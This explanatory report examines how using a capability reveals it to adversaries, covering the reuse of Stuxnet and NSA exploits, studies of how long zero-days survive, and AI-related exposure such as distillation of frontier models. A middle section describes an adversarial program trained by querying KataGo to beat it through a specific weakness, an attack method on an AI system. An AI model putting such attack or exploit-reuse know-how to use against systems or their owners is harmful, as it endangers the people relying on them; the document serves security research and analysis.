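# How using a capability exposes it to adversaries, from cyber weapons to AI models

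## What can an observer learn from a capability in use?

Exposure is what using a capability reveals to other people. Here, a capability is anything that a tool, an AI model or an automated agent can do for its owner, such as breaking into a certain kind of computer, writing a program or winning at Go. The owner can keep it wholly secret only by not using it. Using it lets other people see things such as files on a hacked machine, a chatbot's answers or a player's moves. Anyone who sees these things is an observer, and an observer who uses them against the owner is an adversary.

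Using a capability can reveal it to an adversary, a problem soldiers knew long before computers. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), a catalogue of the ways true information can do harm, describes a country whose enemy watches its improved tactics, soon matches them, and then uses them against it in battle. Companies face a milder version, since a competitor can study a firm's production methods or take its products apart. The problem is sharper in two newer settings. Intelligence agencies keep secret code for breaking into computers, and that code achieves nothing until it reaches someone else's machine. AI companies earn money by letting the public, including their rivals, question their best models.

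### Some terms from hacking and from AI

A computer break-in often starts from a vulnerability. NIST, the US standards agency, defines this in one of its entries as a weakness that someone can exploit or trigger to cause an adverse effect. In software, this means a flaw that lets an outsider break in or make the program misbehave. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. TechTarget's *What is a computer exploit?* explains that once a vendor learns of an exploit, it typically issues a patch, a change that removes the flaw. An exploit is therefore most useful while the vendor does not know about it. A vulnerability that the vendor does not yet know about, and so has not patched, is called a zero-day.

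Google's security analysts define zero-days slightly more broadly, as vulnerabilities that attackers exploited before a patch was public, whether or not the vendor knew about them (The Record, *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*, 2026). By that definition, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 zero-days in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. The count includes only zero-days that someone noticed, so each one is a secret capability that was exposed by its use. The number that attackers used without being noticed is unknown.

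An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights. Companies that sell access to frontier models, the most capable of their time, mostly keep the weights on their own servers and offer an API, an interface through which customers' programs send requests and receive answers. Many models now write out step-by-step text before they answer, but providers mostly hide this reasoning trace or show only a summary. Much of the skill in such models comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and the training software adjusts it towards those that score well. Customers see the resulting behaviour but not the failed attempts or the scores.

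### Four things that use reveals

An observer can learn the most by obtaining the tool itself. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, spread to computers far from its target, and each infected machine held a copy that researchers could analyze.

An observer who captures a tool can learn how it works and sometimes who made it. *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021) examines Jian, an exploit that Microsoft had attributed to a Chinese hacking group, APT31. Its code contained an unusual table of settings for different versions of Windows. Itkin and Cohen, researchers at the security company Check Point, searched for other programs with the same table and found files from the Equation Group, the security industry's name for a hacking team it believes to be a unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Every Equation Group exploit they had analysed, back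 to 2008, also used the same one-letter name for any window it opened, and so did Jian. They conceded that one such match could be a coincidence, but concluded from the evidence as a whole that Jian was a Chinese copy of an American exploit.

In other cases the observer sees only the tool's behaviour. A customer of an AI company gets answers and not the model, but someone can send the model millions of requests and train another model on the replies. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes this method, called distillation, and the NSA (2026) and two other US agencies have accused China-based companies of using it on US frontier models. Recorded network traffic falls somewhere between having the tool and seeing only its behaviour. An observer who records an attack as it crosses a network may capture much of the program's working code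 without finding the program itself on a disk.

Using a capability also leaves products that keep circulating after the work is over. Anyone who compares software before and after a patch can see roughly where the flaw was, regardless of how it was found. A proof produced by an AI model gives readers the complete argument but perhaps almost nothing about how the model found it. Engineers who examine a wrecked machine can learn from the damage what it could not withstand, even if the attacker has wiped every trace of the code.

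An observer can also learn that a capability is possible at all. The usual example is the atomic bomb. In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), the American physicist Henry Smyth looked back on the official account of the bomb project that he had written during the war. He recalled that before the project began, scientists around the world already knew that neutrons split uranium and release enormous energy, that a chain reaction might follow, and by what principles one might separate the isotope needed for a bomb. Until the bombing of Hiroshima, they did not know whether all this could yield a weapon of practical military value. After that, Smyth thought, any great industrial country with competent scientists and engineers could make a bomb, and the only question was when.

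He judged that this certainty, together with the basic principles, probably helped other countries' programmes more than either published information or spying did, though he thought it impossible to estimate how much each had contributed. He had a stake in the question, since much of the published information was his own report. Even with this certainty, each country still had to make a huge industrial effort and solve problems that the report had left out, including an unexpected effect of the gas xenon that very nearly kept the American plutonium plant at Hanford from running.

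Bostrom calls this risk an idea hazard and distinguishes it from a data hazard, where the danger lies in specific information such as a blueprint or a pathogen's genetic sequence. He adds that a demonstration can matter even when the idea is already public, because it directs attention. Someone who wants to do harm has many possible routes to choose from, and can learn from a success elsewhere which one is worth the effort.

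### Copying a capability and making it fail

An observer can reconstruct the capability, which means building a working copy or an equivalent from what they have observed. They can also find a counter, which is a way to make the capability fail, and they can do either without the other.

An observer can copy a capability without countering it, as the Chinese group APT31 did with Jian, its reconstruction of an American hacking tool. Itkin and Cohen trace the original to 2013 or earlier and the copy to 2014. Both relied on the same Windows flaw, which let an intruder with limited rights on a computer take fuller control of it. The flaw stayed open until March 2017, and APT31 had a reason to leave it open, because a patch would have disabled its copy along with the original.

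APT31 did not need to fully understand the exploit to copy it. Jian contained code for Windows 2000, a version that never had the flaw. The American programmers had shared a module between two exploits, one of which did work on Windows 2000, and APT31's programmers apparently kept that code because they did not understand which versions each exploit worked on. They also added a message that wrongly described the flaw as an overflow. APT31's use of Jian eventually exposed the American capability as well as its own, because security staff at the US defence company Lockheed Martin caught Jian and reported it to Microsoft, which patched the flaw.

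The clearest evidence that an adversary can develop a counter without a copy of the capability comes from the board game Go. KataGo is a program that learned to play Go far better than any human through reinforcement learning, by playing against itself and favouring moves that led to wins. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a second program trained purely to beat KataGo. During training, this program could query KataGo's network for its output in any position but had no access to its weights. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, after training with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Its method was to lure KataGo into letting a large ring of KataGo's stones be captured.

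The program that beat KataGo was a poor Go player. Human amateurs beat it, even though KataGo defeats professionals. Wang and colleagues looked for this circular pattern because it indicates that their program had found a particular weakness in KataGo and had not simply become the stronger player. They could learn more than a spectator could, though, because KataGo is public and anyone can run and test it without limit. An opponent with only the records of its past games would presumably have had a much harder time finding the weakness.

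### Theft, leaks and publication

Owners can also lose exclusive control of a capability without using it. An intruder may copy a model's weights from the company's servers, an employee may take the files, or the owner may decide to publish them. Bostrom, who focuses on the harm, mentions observed tactics, spies and leaks together. But how a capability gets out matters to an owner deciding whether to use it, because holding it back prevents only the exposure that comes from use.

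How adversaries obtain a capability also affects what they get. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it at full strength, while someone who has only its answers must train another model to imitate them. A leak of hacking tools likewise gives attackers working files. From August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released Equation Group tools in stages. Other attackers used some of them in WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks that caused billions of dollars in damage, according to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019).

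Symantec's *Buckeye* dates the first known use of an Equation Group backdoor by Buckeye, a Chinese-linked group, to March 2016, about a year before the Shadow Brokers released that tool. Buckeye's version differed from the leaked one and seemed to be newer. The group never used the software with which the Equation Group managed its tools, which suggested to Symantec that it had obtained only a few of them. This is what one would expect of an observer, who sees only the tools that an attacker deploys. Symantec thought that Buckeye might have rebuilt the tools from captured network traffic, and it found less support for the alternatives, a badly secured Equation Group server or a disloyal insider. In a statement reproduced in Scoop's *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers*, the company said this was the first time it had seen a group recover unknown tools used against it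 and then use them on others, a possibility long discussed in theory.

CERT-EU (2019), the computer emergency team of the EU institutions, also thought an infected machine or network traffic was the likely source, but cautioned that nobody else had corroborated the report. Itkin and Cohen wrote two years later that their colleagues at Check Point, who had studied the same tool, also believed it came from captured traffic. This is still an inference from the tool's design and the dates. How APT31 got the original files for Jian is no clearer. APT31 may have captured them when the Equation Group attacked a Chinese target, or on a third party's network that both groups had broken into. Either would count as exposure through use. APT31 may also have broken into the Equation Group's own infrastructure, which would be theft.

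Unlike in all of these cases, the owner of a capability chooses what to reveal when publishing it. An official checked the Smyth Report paragraph by paragraph against written criteria before President Truman approved its release. Smyth recalled that even the people responsible for secrecy wanted it published, because an official account would limit what anyone else on the project could reveal. The developer of an open-weight model similarly chooses what to release and when, whereas an agency that uses a secret exploit cannot choose what the victim finds.

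### What decides how much the owner loses

Four things affect the size of the loss. The first is how much each output reveals. A file containing a whole exploit reveals nearly everything, and a model's reasoning trace reveals more than its final answer. The second is how many outputs an observer can see, which may be a single attack or a model's answers to a million questions. The third is how general the revealed part is. A flaw in one version of one program is of little use to somebody whose targets run something else, while a technique may carry over to many programs. The fourth is how long observers need to act on what they have seen. If they need years, the owner may have moved on to something better by then, but if they need only days, the owner may lose the capability while still relying on it.

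## Did other attackers reuse Stuxnet and later cyber weapons?

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, and it damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. It altered the code on industrial controllers, the small computers that run machinery, and hid the changes from the plant's staff. The New York Times reported in June 2012 that the United States and Israel had released it together, according to The Intercept's *NSA Claims Iran Learned from Western Cyberattacks* (2015).

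Most of the computers that engineers use to program such controllers are not on a network, so the attackers could not count on directing the worm from outside. They therefore put everything the sabotage needed into the worm, as Symantec explained in its *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), so anyone who found a copy had the complete weapon.

### How analysts found Stuxnet and took it apart

The oldest known version of Stuxnet attracted no public notice. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found in *Stuxnet 0.5* that someone submitted it to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007. It spread only through infected project files for the Siemens software that engineers use to program controllers, and it attacked the plant by closing valves. Versions from June 2009 onwards changed the speed of the centrifuges instead. They also spread far more aggressively, through USB drives and across local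 networks, which gave security companies many more chances to find a copy.

The Belarusian company VirusBlokAda reported Stuxnet on 17 June 2010. On 16 July Microsoft warned of a flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files, which let the worm spread from USB drives, and on 2 August it released a patch. On 6 August Symantec described how Stuxnet could hide code on a controller. On 30 September, little more than three months after the first report, Symantec published a comprehensive analysis of how the weapon worked, which anyone could read.

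The captured copies also revealed where and when the attackers had struck. Each time Stuxnet infected a computer, it recorded the time and some details of the machine inside itself, so every copy held a list of the computers it had passed through. Symantec collected 3,280 copies and traced about 12,000 infections back to ten starting points at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. It also dated the waves of attack, which ran from June 2009 to May 2010. By late September 2010 Symantec had counted roughly 100,000 infected computers, about 60% of them in Iran. Its analysts thought the attackers had probably finished their initial attack before anyone discovered the worm, in which case they lost the tool after it had already done much of what they built it to do.

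### Which parts other attackers could use

Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control system security, argued that most of Stuxnet had nothing to do with centrifuges. He sorted its exploits into four groups by what they affected.

| Group | What it affected | What others could reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Windows computers of all kinds | The exploits themselves, wherever owners had not installed the patches |
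| Engineering software | Windows programs for setting up and monitoring Siemens controllers | The exploits, at any site with the same software |
| Controllers | Two series of Siemens controllers, whatever machinery they ran | The code, against those two series; only the concepts, against other makes |
| Physical process | The IR-1 centrifuges at Natanz | Little beyond the general idea of wearing out machinery through its motors |

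The operating-system group also included two stolen digital certificates, which made Stuxnet's files look like the work of legitimate companies. The issuer, Verisign, revoked one on 16 July 2010 and the other six days later, so they lost their value almost at once. Langner expected the controller group to last much longer, because its weaknesses were features of the product rather than programming mistakes and so were hard for the manufacturer to remove.

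He also rejected the argument that copying Stuxnet would take as many resources as creating it. He compared Stuxnet to the first atomic bomb, which took a genius and the Manhattan Project to build, but whose design ordinary engineers could copy. The remaining obstacle for would-be nuclear powers was getting fissile material, and a cyber weapon needs no comparable material. He even expected that someone could package the design into software that unskilled people could use.

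Symantec's account of the original effort gives a reason to doubt that other attackers could easily reuse Stuxnet, since the work of tailoring it to one plant would not help them attack another. Every controller has its own configuration, so the attackers first needed the plant's design documents. They then needed a replica of the equipment for testing, and perhaps five to ten core developers for six months, besides testers and managers. The early version that McDonald and colleagues studied checked for equipment labels that matched the layout of Natanz and for groups of up to 164 centrifuges, and it could wait about 30 days for the plant to settle into steady operation before it did anything.

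Langner answered that an imitator need not be so precise. Someone content to stop a factory or break some equipment could use the controller exploits without knowing much about the process. So he and the sceptics disagreed partly about what a copycat would want. Those who pictured a second Stuxnet as another slow, hidden act of sabotage had good reason to think it difficult, but Langner was also worried about cruder attacks.

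### The long afterlife of the shortcut flaw

Other attackers reused the Windows part of Stuxnet first. Harley (2010), a researcher at the security company ESET, reported that by 20 July 2010 the company had detected several simple worms whose makers were experimenting with shortcut files. By 23 July it had found a new family of malicious programs that used the same flaw as Stuxnet to install keystroke-recording software. It had also found an older worm to which somebody had added the exploit. This was five weeks after VirusBlokAda's report and ten days before Microsoft's patch.

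Harley thought these programs were far less sophisticated than Stuxnet and were the work of "bottom feeders" who seized on flaws that others had pointed out. He had expected such imitators once demonstration code began to circulate. They probably learned the technique from this public discussion, without needing to find and study a copy of Stuxnet. Stuxnet's use had exposed it to defenders, who published what they found, and this drew in people who could not have done the analysis themselves.

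A criminal program had already exploited the flaw in November 2008, according to Symantec's timeline, while the first Stuxnet version to do so dates from March 2010. A security magazine had also published details of another of Stuxnet's "zero-days", in the Windows printing service, in April 2009. Microsoft patched neither flaw until Stuxnet was discovered. The discovery therefore ended the secrecy that some attackers had relied on, as well as giving many more a new method.

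The Russian security company Kaspersky kept detecting attacks on the shortcut flaw for years after the patch. It recorded 50 million detections on nearly 19 million machines between November 2013 and June 2014, according to *The Stuxnet vulnerability is still one of the most exploited flaws* (Paganini, 2017). Threatpost reported that among Kaspersky users who encountered any exploit, 27% encountered one for this flaw in 2015 and 25% in 2016. The next most common exploit in 2016, for Android phones, reached 16% of these users.

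These large numbers measure attempts that Kaspersky's software detected, not successful break-ins. The percentages also don't cover all of its customers, most of whom may never have encountered an exploit. Kaspersky suggested that the flaw ranked so high because worms that used it kept recreating themselves on networks with unpatched machines, so many of the detections may reflect old infections that were never cleaned up. Stuxnet itself probably accounts for few of them, since its makers programmed it to stop spreading in June 2012. Microsoft's original patch was also incomplete, and the company issued another about five years later.

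### Programs from the same developers

Two programs can share similar code because the same or allied developers made both, rather than because one attacker copied another. This is why Duqu and Flame, two spying programs that researchers found after Stuxnet, resemble it. Analysts place a third, Gauss, in the same family. McDonald and colleagues found that the earliest Stuxnet was partly built on Flame's underlying software. Later versions used a different platform, on which the developers had rewritten some of Flame's components. The two platforms differed enough to suggest separate teams, though the teams seem to have shared their work. Such reuse by a capability's owner is not evidence of what outsiders can learn from it.

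Reuse can be difficult to tell from shared authorship. In April 2017 the Shadow Brokers released a tool that produced almost the same script as one in Stuxnet. Paganini (2017), in *The alleged link between the Shadow Brokers data leak and the Stuxnet*, reported that Liam O'Murchu, one of the Symantec analysts, thought the connection was strong but did not amount to proof. The tool was dated 9 September 2010, some months after Stuxnet's discovery and shortly before the same code appeared in Metasploit, a public toolkit for security testing. The Equation Group might have helped write Stuxnet, or one of its programmers might have copied the script from public accounts of it.

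### What Iran learned

As the target, Iran could observe these attacks more closely than most. In a document from April 2013, the NSA assessed what Iran had learned from them. The agency wrote it to prepare for a meeting with its British counterpart, GCHQ. Edward Snowden leaked the document, and The Intercept published it in February 2015.

In August 2012, an attack that researchers call Shamoon destroyed data on tens of thousands of computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. The NSA described it as the first destructive attack it had observed from Iran. Iran's own oil industry had suffered a similar attack that April. In a passage that Meister reproduced in *Wie man in den Wald ruft*, the agency credited Iran with "a clear ability to learn from the capabilities and actions of others".

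The Intercept summarised this as a worry that Iran was studying and then replicating Western tactics. That goes somewhat further than the passage, in which the NSA called the two attacks similar but did not mention shared code. According to an article that We Need More Science reposted in 2015, Kaspersky analysts thought that the Aramco attack's crude design, its errors and the statements of a group that claimed it pointed to activists rather than Iranian state programmers. The NSA had access to intercepted communications that Kaspersky did not have. It cited such intercepts for a separate series of attacks on American banks, which it considered retaliation, but the passage on Aramco gives no evidence for the attribution.

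If the NSA was right about Iran, Iran may have learned simply that wiping an oil company's computers works and how much damage it does. It would not have needed a captured tool to try the same on somebody else. This is close to what Bostrom calls an idea hazard. Iran also found some actual tools. TimesLIVE's *Document reveals escalating cyberwar between Iran, US* (2015) reported that the same document describes how the United States and Britain worked together to contain the damage after Iran discovered some of their hacking tools in 2012. What Iran did with those tools is not public.

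### Buckeye and the recorded attack

The best evidence that an attacker rebuilt a tool after watching it in use concerns Buckeye, a Chinese-linked group that had an Equation Group backdoor a year before the Shadow Brokers released it. Symantec dates the first known use to 31 March 2016, against a target in Hong Kong. In its 2019 report, Symantec could only suggest that Buckeye had worked from captured network traffic. A few months later, Lechtik and Grossman (2019), in *UPSynergy*, found several traces of captured traffic in the program that Buckeye used to break into computers and install the backdoor.

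Buckeye's programmers had built every network message by hand and filled many of them with fixed values. Some of these values were identification numbers that normally change with each connection, so a programmer would have no reason to fix them unless they came from an example. The program also contained unused message fragments, with identification numbers close to the ones it did use, and leftover text that looked like the name of a computer and its user.

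The original exploit did not work on newer versions of Windows. The Equation Group had solved this by reusing part of another of its exploits, while Buckeye found a zero-day of its own to do the same job. Lechtik and Grossman argued that Buckeye would not have needed to do this if it had possessed the American group's files.

Buckeye, however, seems to have reused the code of the American backdoor itself unchanged, inside layers of encryption that Lechtik and Grossman thought were meant to hide its origin. This combination makes sense if Buckeye worked from a recording of an attack. The backdoor has to cross the network to reach the victim, so anyone recording the attack can capture it. But the program that launches the attack stays on the attacker's machine, and an observer has to reconstruct it from the messages it sends.

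This evidence is circumstantial because nobody has published the recording, but it is considerably stronger than what was available when CERT-EU urged caution in May 2019. Lechtik and Grossman thought the Equation Group had most likely attacked a Chinese network that Buckeye was monitoring. They estimated that Buckeye had obtained the exploit for a fraction of the original cost. Buckeye still needed people who knew the relevant part of Windows well enough to find a new flaw in it. Its exploit took fewer steps than the American one but was slightly more likely to crash the victim's computer.

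Buckeye's known activity ended in mid-2017, but its copy of the tool remained in use until at least September 2018, alongside different malware. Symantec did not know whether the group had changed its other tools or passed this one on. Someone was still developing it in March 2019, eleven days after Microsoft patched the zero-day that Buckeye had found.

### Jian and the captured files

The evidence of copying is stronger for Jian, APT31's copy of an American exploit, though the evidence for how the copying happened is weaker. Itkin and Cohen dated the earliest build of Jian to October 2014 and the complete tool to May 2015. To test whether two teams could have written the same code independently, they recreated the American exploit and changed some of its arbitrary values, such as the number of a print job and a two-character name for a document. The changed version worked just as well,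 so the flaw did not require the original values, yet Jian and the American exploit had exactly the same ones. Speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean told them that the two characters made no sense together in any of those languages.

Itkin and Cohen found no sign that both sides had copied some unknown third program. They also concluded that APT31 must have had the files themselves, in both 32-bit and 64-bit versions, not just a recording of traffic.

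The type of exploit is slight evidence that the original was captured during an American operation rather than stolen from the Equation Group's own systems. Jian and its original work only on a computer that an intruder has already entered, so operators have to run them on the victim's machine, where the victim may find them. The American toolkit also held three other exploits of this type, and Itkin and Cohen had no indication that APT31 had a copy of the one that most resembled Jian's original. A thief inside the Equation Group's systems might have taken more, but might also have reached only part of them. The published evidence doesn't settle the question.

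### EternalBlue and the leak

The Shadow Brokers' releases did far more damage than anything Buckeye or APT31 is known to have done with their copies, but the damage came from publishing the files rather than from the Equation Group's use of them. The Shadow Brokers first offered the files at auction. In January 2017 they published a list showing that they had the Equation Group's main Windows exploits. Microsoft patched the most serious flaws on 14 March, and on 14 April the Shadow Brokers released the working files, including an exploit code-named EternalBlue. Attackers used it in the WannaCry outbreak in May, two months after the patch.

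WannaCry is better evidence of the danger of storing cyber weapons than of the danger of using them, though people often cite it as proof that governments arm their enemies through use. The leak would have put the same files in the same hands even if the NSA had never used EternalBlue. It also reached everybody at once, whereas Buckeye had good reason to keep its copy to itself, and Symantec found only a handful of targets in Asia and Europe. Microsoft's March 2017 patch also removed a flaw on which Buckeye's copy depended, so the leak probably deprived Buckeye of part of what it had gained by observation.

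### Coruna, an iPhone kit with three owners

In the newest case, a powerful tool moved quickly from spies to criminals. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 exploits that could break into iPhones running versions of iOS released between September 2019 and December 2023. A victim only had to open a web page. In February 2025 Google captured parts of the kit from an attack by a customer of a surveillance company, a business that sells hacking tools to governments. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group used the same kit against Ukrainians. By the end of the year a criminal group operating from China had put it on many fake financial websites to steal from cryptocurrency wallets.

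Google could not say how the kit had changed hands, but thought the pattern suggested an active market in second-hand exploits. The groups do not seem to have copied the kit from attacks they had observed, as Buckeye did. Google found that the kit sent to Ukrainian phones was identical to the one it had seen in February. It also retrieved all the exploits from the fake financial websites and found that the criminals had in one instance used a debug version, which programmers keep for testing and which revealed the developers' internal names. The victims of the earlier attacks are unlikely to have received a debug version, so somebody probably obtained it from a person or a system close to the developers.

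Kaspersky's *Coruna* adds evidence about where the kit began. In 2023 the company noticed odd traffic from phones on its office Wi-Fi and discovered Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign against iPhones. Coruna exploits two of the flaws used in that campaign. That alone would prove little, because the details were public and other researchers had written exploits for the flaws without seeing the original code. But when Kaspersky compared the code, it found that one Coruna exploit was an updated version of the Triangulation one. The exploit contained checks for processors released months after Apple had fixed the flaws, apparently because it shared source code with newer exploits. Whoever made Coruna had the Triangulation exploit's source code and kept developing it after the campaign was exposed in 2023.

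There is some evidence that the developer was American. Two former employees of the US defence contractor L3Harris said anonymously that its hacking division, Trenchant, had built at least part of the kit (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026, *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence*). The company did not respond. The mobile security company iVerify independently noted similarities between the kit and earlier tools from groups affiliated with the US government (The Hacker News, 2026).

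Coruna has since spread much further. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) linked more than 480 advertising domains to a single operation between May and November 2026, which targeted iPhone users in over 47 countries with Coruna and a newer kit, DarkSword. Its operators also had an exploit, built partly from DarkSword's code, for phones already patched against DarkSword. On 30 November WhatsApp announced that it would require everyone on a vulnerable version of iOS to update. It did not name the kits, but The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (2026) considered Coruna and DarkSword the likely cause and called their leak a crucial factor in the spread of such attacks.

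### Was Stuxnet a blueprint?

Langner was right that exposure would give many people access to the general parts of Stuxnet. The shortcut flaw reached ordinary criminals before there was a patch, and by the time he wrote, testing kits included Stuxnet's Windows exploits. If Lechtik and Grossman's estimate for Buckeye is sound, he was also right that copying can be much cheaper than invention.

His larger fear, that ordinary engineers would copy the design and use it against other plants, has much less support. The attacks that Harley and Kaspersky recorded used one Windows flaw and show no sign that anyone had adopted the controller code. Buckeye and APT31 did rebuild whole American exploits, but they were capable espionage groups rather than amateurs, and they chose tools for breaking into Windows, which were useful against almost any target, rather than tools for sabotage.

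The two apparent captures in over a decade may be an undercount, because researchers could recognise them only through an unusual leak. Itkin and Cohen identified Jian because the Shadow Brokers had published the original, and Symantec needed the same leak to see whose backdoor Buckeye was using. Even with the originals available, the Buckeye case took three years to come out and Jian more than six. When an agency's tools have not leaked, outsiders have nothing to compare a copy with and will take it for the copier's own work, as Microsoft did with Jian.

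## How long does a cyber weapon keep its value once used?

An attacker can use a cyber weapon more than once, despite the common claim that the victim will find it after the first use and the software's maker will then patch the flaw it relied on. Stuxnet's makers attacked Iranian organisations in waves for almost a year before anyone reported the worm. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist broke into at least four websites through the same undocumented weakness in WordPress, a program for running websites. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the case in its review of how criminals and spies abused the AI company's Claude models.

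*Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* explains why an attacker can reuse a weapon. The victim must first notice the attack, then find the flaw and analyse the weapon to learn how to recognise it. Someone then has to write a patch, and people have to install it. Until they do, the attacker can use the weapon against other targets and sometimes against the same one. The attacker can lengthen this period by making the weapon harder to detect or remove.

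How long a cyber weapon lasts therefore depends on two probabilities. Persistence is the chance that an unused weapon will still work in the next period, and stealth is the chance that it will still work then if its owner uses it now. Researchers have measured persistence fairly well, at least for the years before 2017. Stealth is much harder to measure because usually only the attacker knows when a weapon was first used.

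### Why cyber weapons go stale

Smeets argues in *A Matter of Time* that cyber weapons can cause harm only temporarily, and that this makes them different from other weapons in both degree and kind. Tanks also become obsolete, but a software update can block a cyber weapon on every computer that installs it.

According to Smeets, how long a cyber weapon keeps its value depends on five things: the type of vulnerability, how the weapon gains access, its payload (the part that does the damage), the attacker, and the defender. Stuxnet's stolen certificates became useless long before its controller code was likely to, and the worm attracted public notice only after its makers had made it spread more widely. A payload like Shamoon's, which wiped an oil company's computers, cannot go unnoticed for long, but one that copies files might. A weapon's lifespan also depends on how well the attacker hides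 it and how quickly defenders patch.

Smeets concludes that short-lived weapons favour great powers, presumably because a state must keep replacing them and so needs permanent staff and a steady budget. Such weapons also change states' incentives to cooperate on offence, and must be funded differently from conventional weapons programmes. Smeets also suggests that their short life might explain why states have used cyber weapons less than spying tools. These conclusions all depend on how quickly the weapons lose their effectiveness.

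### The life of an exploit that stays secret

The best data on persistence come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from RAND, a US research institute. It covers 207 zero-day exploits that a private group of vulnerability researchers collected between 2002 and 2016. Ablon and Bogart believed the collection resembled what a sophisticated government might hold. They called an exploit dead once its flaw was publicly known.

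By March 2016, 83 of the exploits were publicly known and 79 were still secret. Thirteen of the secret ones affected products that their makers no longer maintained, so nobody would ever patch the flaws. Another 21 worked only against older versions of the software, because programmers had accidentally removed the flaws while revising it. The status of the remaining 24 was uncertain.

Ablon and Bogart estimated how long exploits live using a method from medical research that accounts for patients who are still alive when a study ends. For each age, it estimates the share that survives, using every exploit they had followed to that age. They applied it to the 127 exploits that had a known discovery date and were clearly alive or dead. Half survived at least 5.07 years, though because the sample was small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3.7 to 7.6 years. A quarter were dead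 after about a year and a half, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

The figure people usually quote from the study, an average life of 6.9 years, is less certain. Many of the exploits were still alive, so Ablon and Bogart had to extend the survival curve beyond their data. Their model assumes that the risk of death is the same at every age, but exploits in their data seemed more likely to die when young.

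Ablon and Bogart found nothing that reliably predicted how long an exploit would last. The kind of flaw, the operating system and whether the software's source code was public made no statistically significant difference, but so few exploits had died that a real difference could have gone undetected. The group had bought seven of the dead exploits from outsiders, and these had lasted only 521 days on average. Ablon and Bogart thought this might be a reason to develop exploits in-house, though seven is a very small sample.

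*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* also estimated the share of flaws in a private collection that outsiders find independently. The median was 0.87% over 90 days and 5.76% over a year. Over the full 14 years of data, the share was 40%.

The yearly figure of 5.76% seems too low to fit the survival curve. At that rate, only about 9% of exploits would be dead after a year and a half, but 25% of the 127 were. One reason is probably that a collection contains many old exploits that have outlived their riskiest years. The figure is also a median, which a few bad years hardly affect, and the survival analysis excluded flaws that nobody would ever patch. For somebody planning to rely on a newly built exploit, the 25% is therefore a better guide than the 5.76%.

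### How often somebody else finds the same flaw

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) reached higher estimates from a different kind of evidence. They collected 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all of them serious, in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. Two or more parties had separately reported 340 of these, or 12.7%. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. OpenSSL's rate was only 3.5%, but its records were poor. They listed a single discoverer for the Heartbleed flaw, which two teams had found within days of each other.

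| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 207 exploits in one private collection | 2,679 flaws reported to the makers of four programs |
| What counts as a second discovery | Somebody outside the group makes the flaw public | A second party reports the flaw before a patch is out |
| Rate after about three months | 0.87% | 9.5% for Chrome, 20.2% for Android |
| Rate after a year | 5.76% | About 11% for Chrome, 22% for Android |

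Herr and colleagues specifically rejected RAND's 90-day figure, but thought most of the gap came from differences in the questions and data. Their sample consisted of flaws that people had chosen to report, often for a reward, which are presumably easier to find than the flaws specialists select for breaking into well-defended computers. About 60% of the flaws in RAND's collection were in closed-source software, mainly Microsoft's, whereas Herr and colleagues studied open-source software.

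Many people also search popular software for vulnerabilities at the same time with similar tools. In Chrome, the largest group of second reports of the same vulnerability arrived within a week of the first, and in both Chrome and Android more than 60% arrived within a month. A private group that uses its own methods on software fewer people search should expect others to find the same vulnerabilities less often.

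Both studies could miss second discoveries. Once a patch is public, nobody gains much by reporting the flaw again, and criminals never report it. RAND could see only discoveries that became public, so if another country's agency found the same flaw and kept quiet, the exploit still counted as alive. In slides presenting the RAND study, Ablon (2017) noted that comparing several private collections would have been ideal.

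Other errors make the rediscovery rate look too high. Herr and colleagues lowered their original rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points, mainly because automated tests and repeat reports by the same person had inflated the count for Chrome. They also conceded that some second discoveries may not be independent, since researchers watch one another's work and look for flaws where others have just found them.

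RAND's figures are the better guide for the owner of a cyber weapon, because they concern flaws that people selected for attack. Herr and colleagues accepted that their own rates might not apply to an intelligence agency's stock. An earlier version of their paper applied the rates to an estimate of the NSA's holdings, but they removed that passage because no public research shows how the flaws that governments keep differ from others. They noted that someone else's attacks had already exposed one of the five serious flaws in the Shadow Brokers' leak, which would be a rate of 20%, but warned against relying on such a small and possibly unrepresentative sample.

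### What happens after the first use

Neither study measured how use affects an exploit. Ablon and Bogart asked researchers who build exploits what usually ends an exploit's life. Most blamed changes to the software, and some blamed discovery by another researcher. None thought a customer's use had ever exposed one of their exploits. But the researchers do not know whether, when or how customers use their exploits, and one team estimated that about half of its exploits never found a buyer. The researchers' answers are therefore weak evidence that use is harmless.

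Known cases give a better idea, although they include only attacks that somebody eventually noticed. Stuxnet's shortcut flaw remained unpatched for 46 days after VirusBlokAda reported it. The two Equation Group tools that Buckeye and APT31 copied lasted longer, because neither group had any reason to report the flaws. The tool Buckeye copied kept working for about a year after the group first used its copy. The original of Jian, APT31's copy, kept working for more than two years after APT31 obtained it, if the group captured it during an American operation. The Americans could have gone on using both tools, but they may not have known that others had them too.

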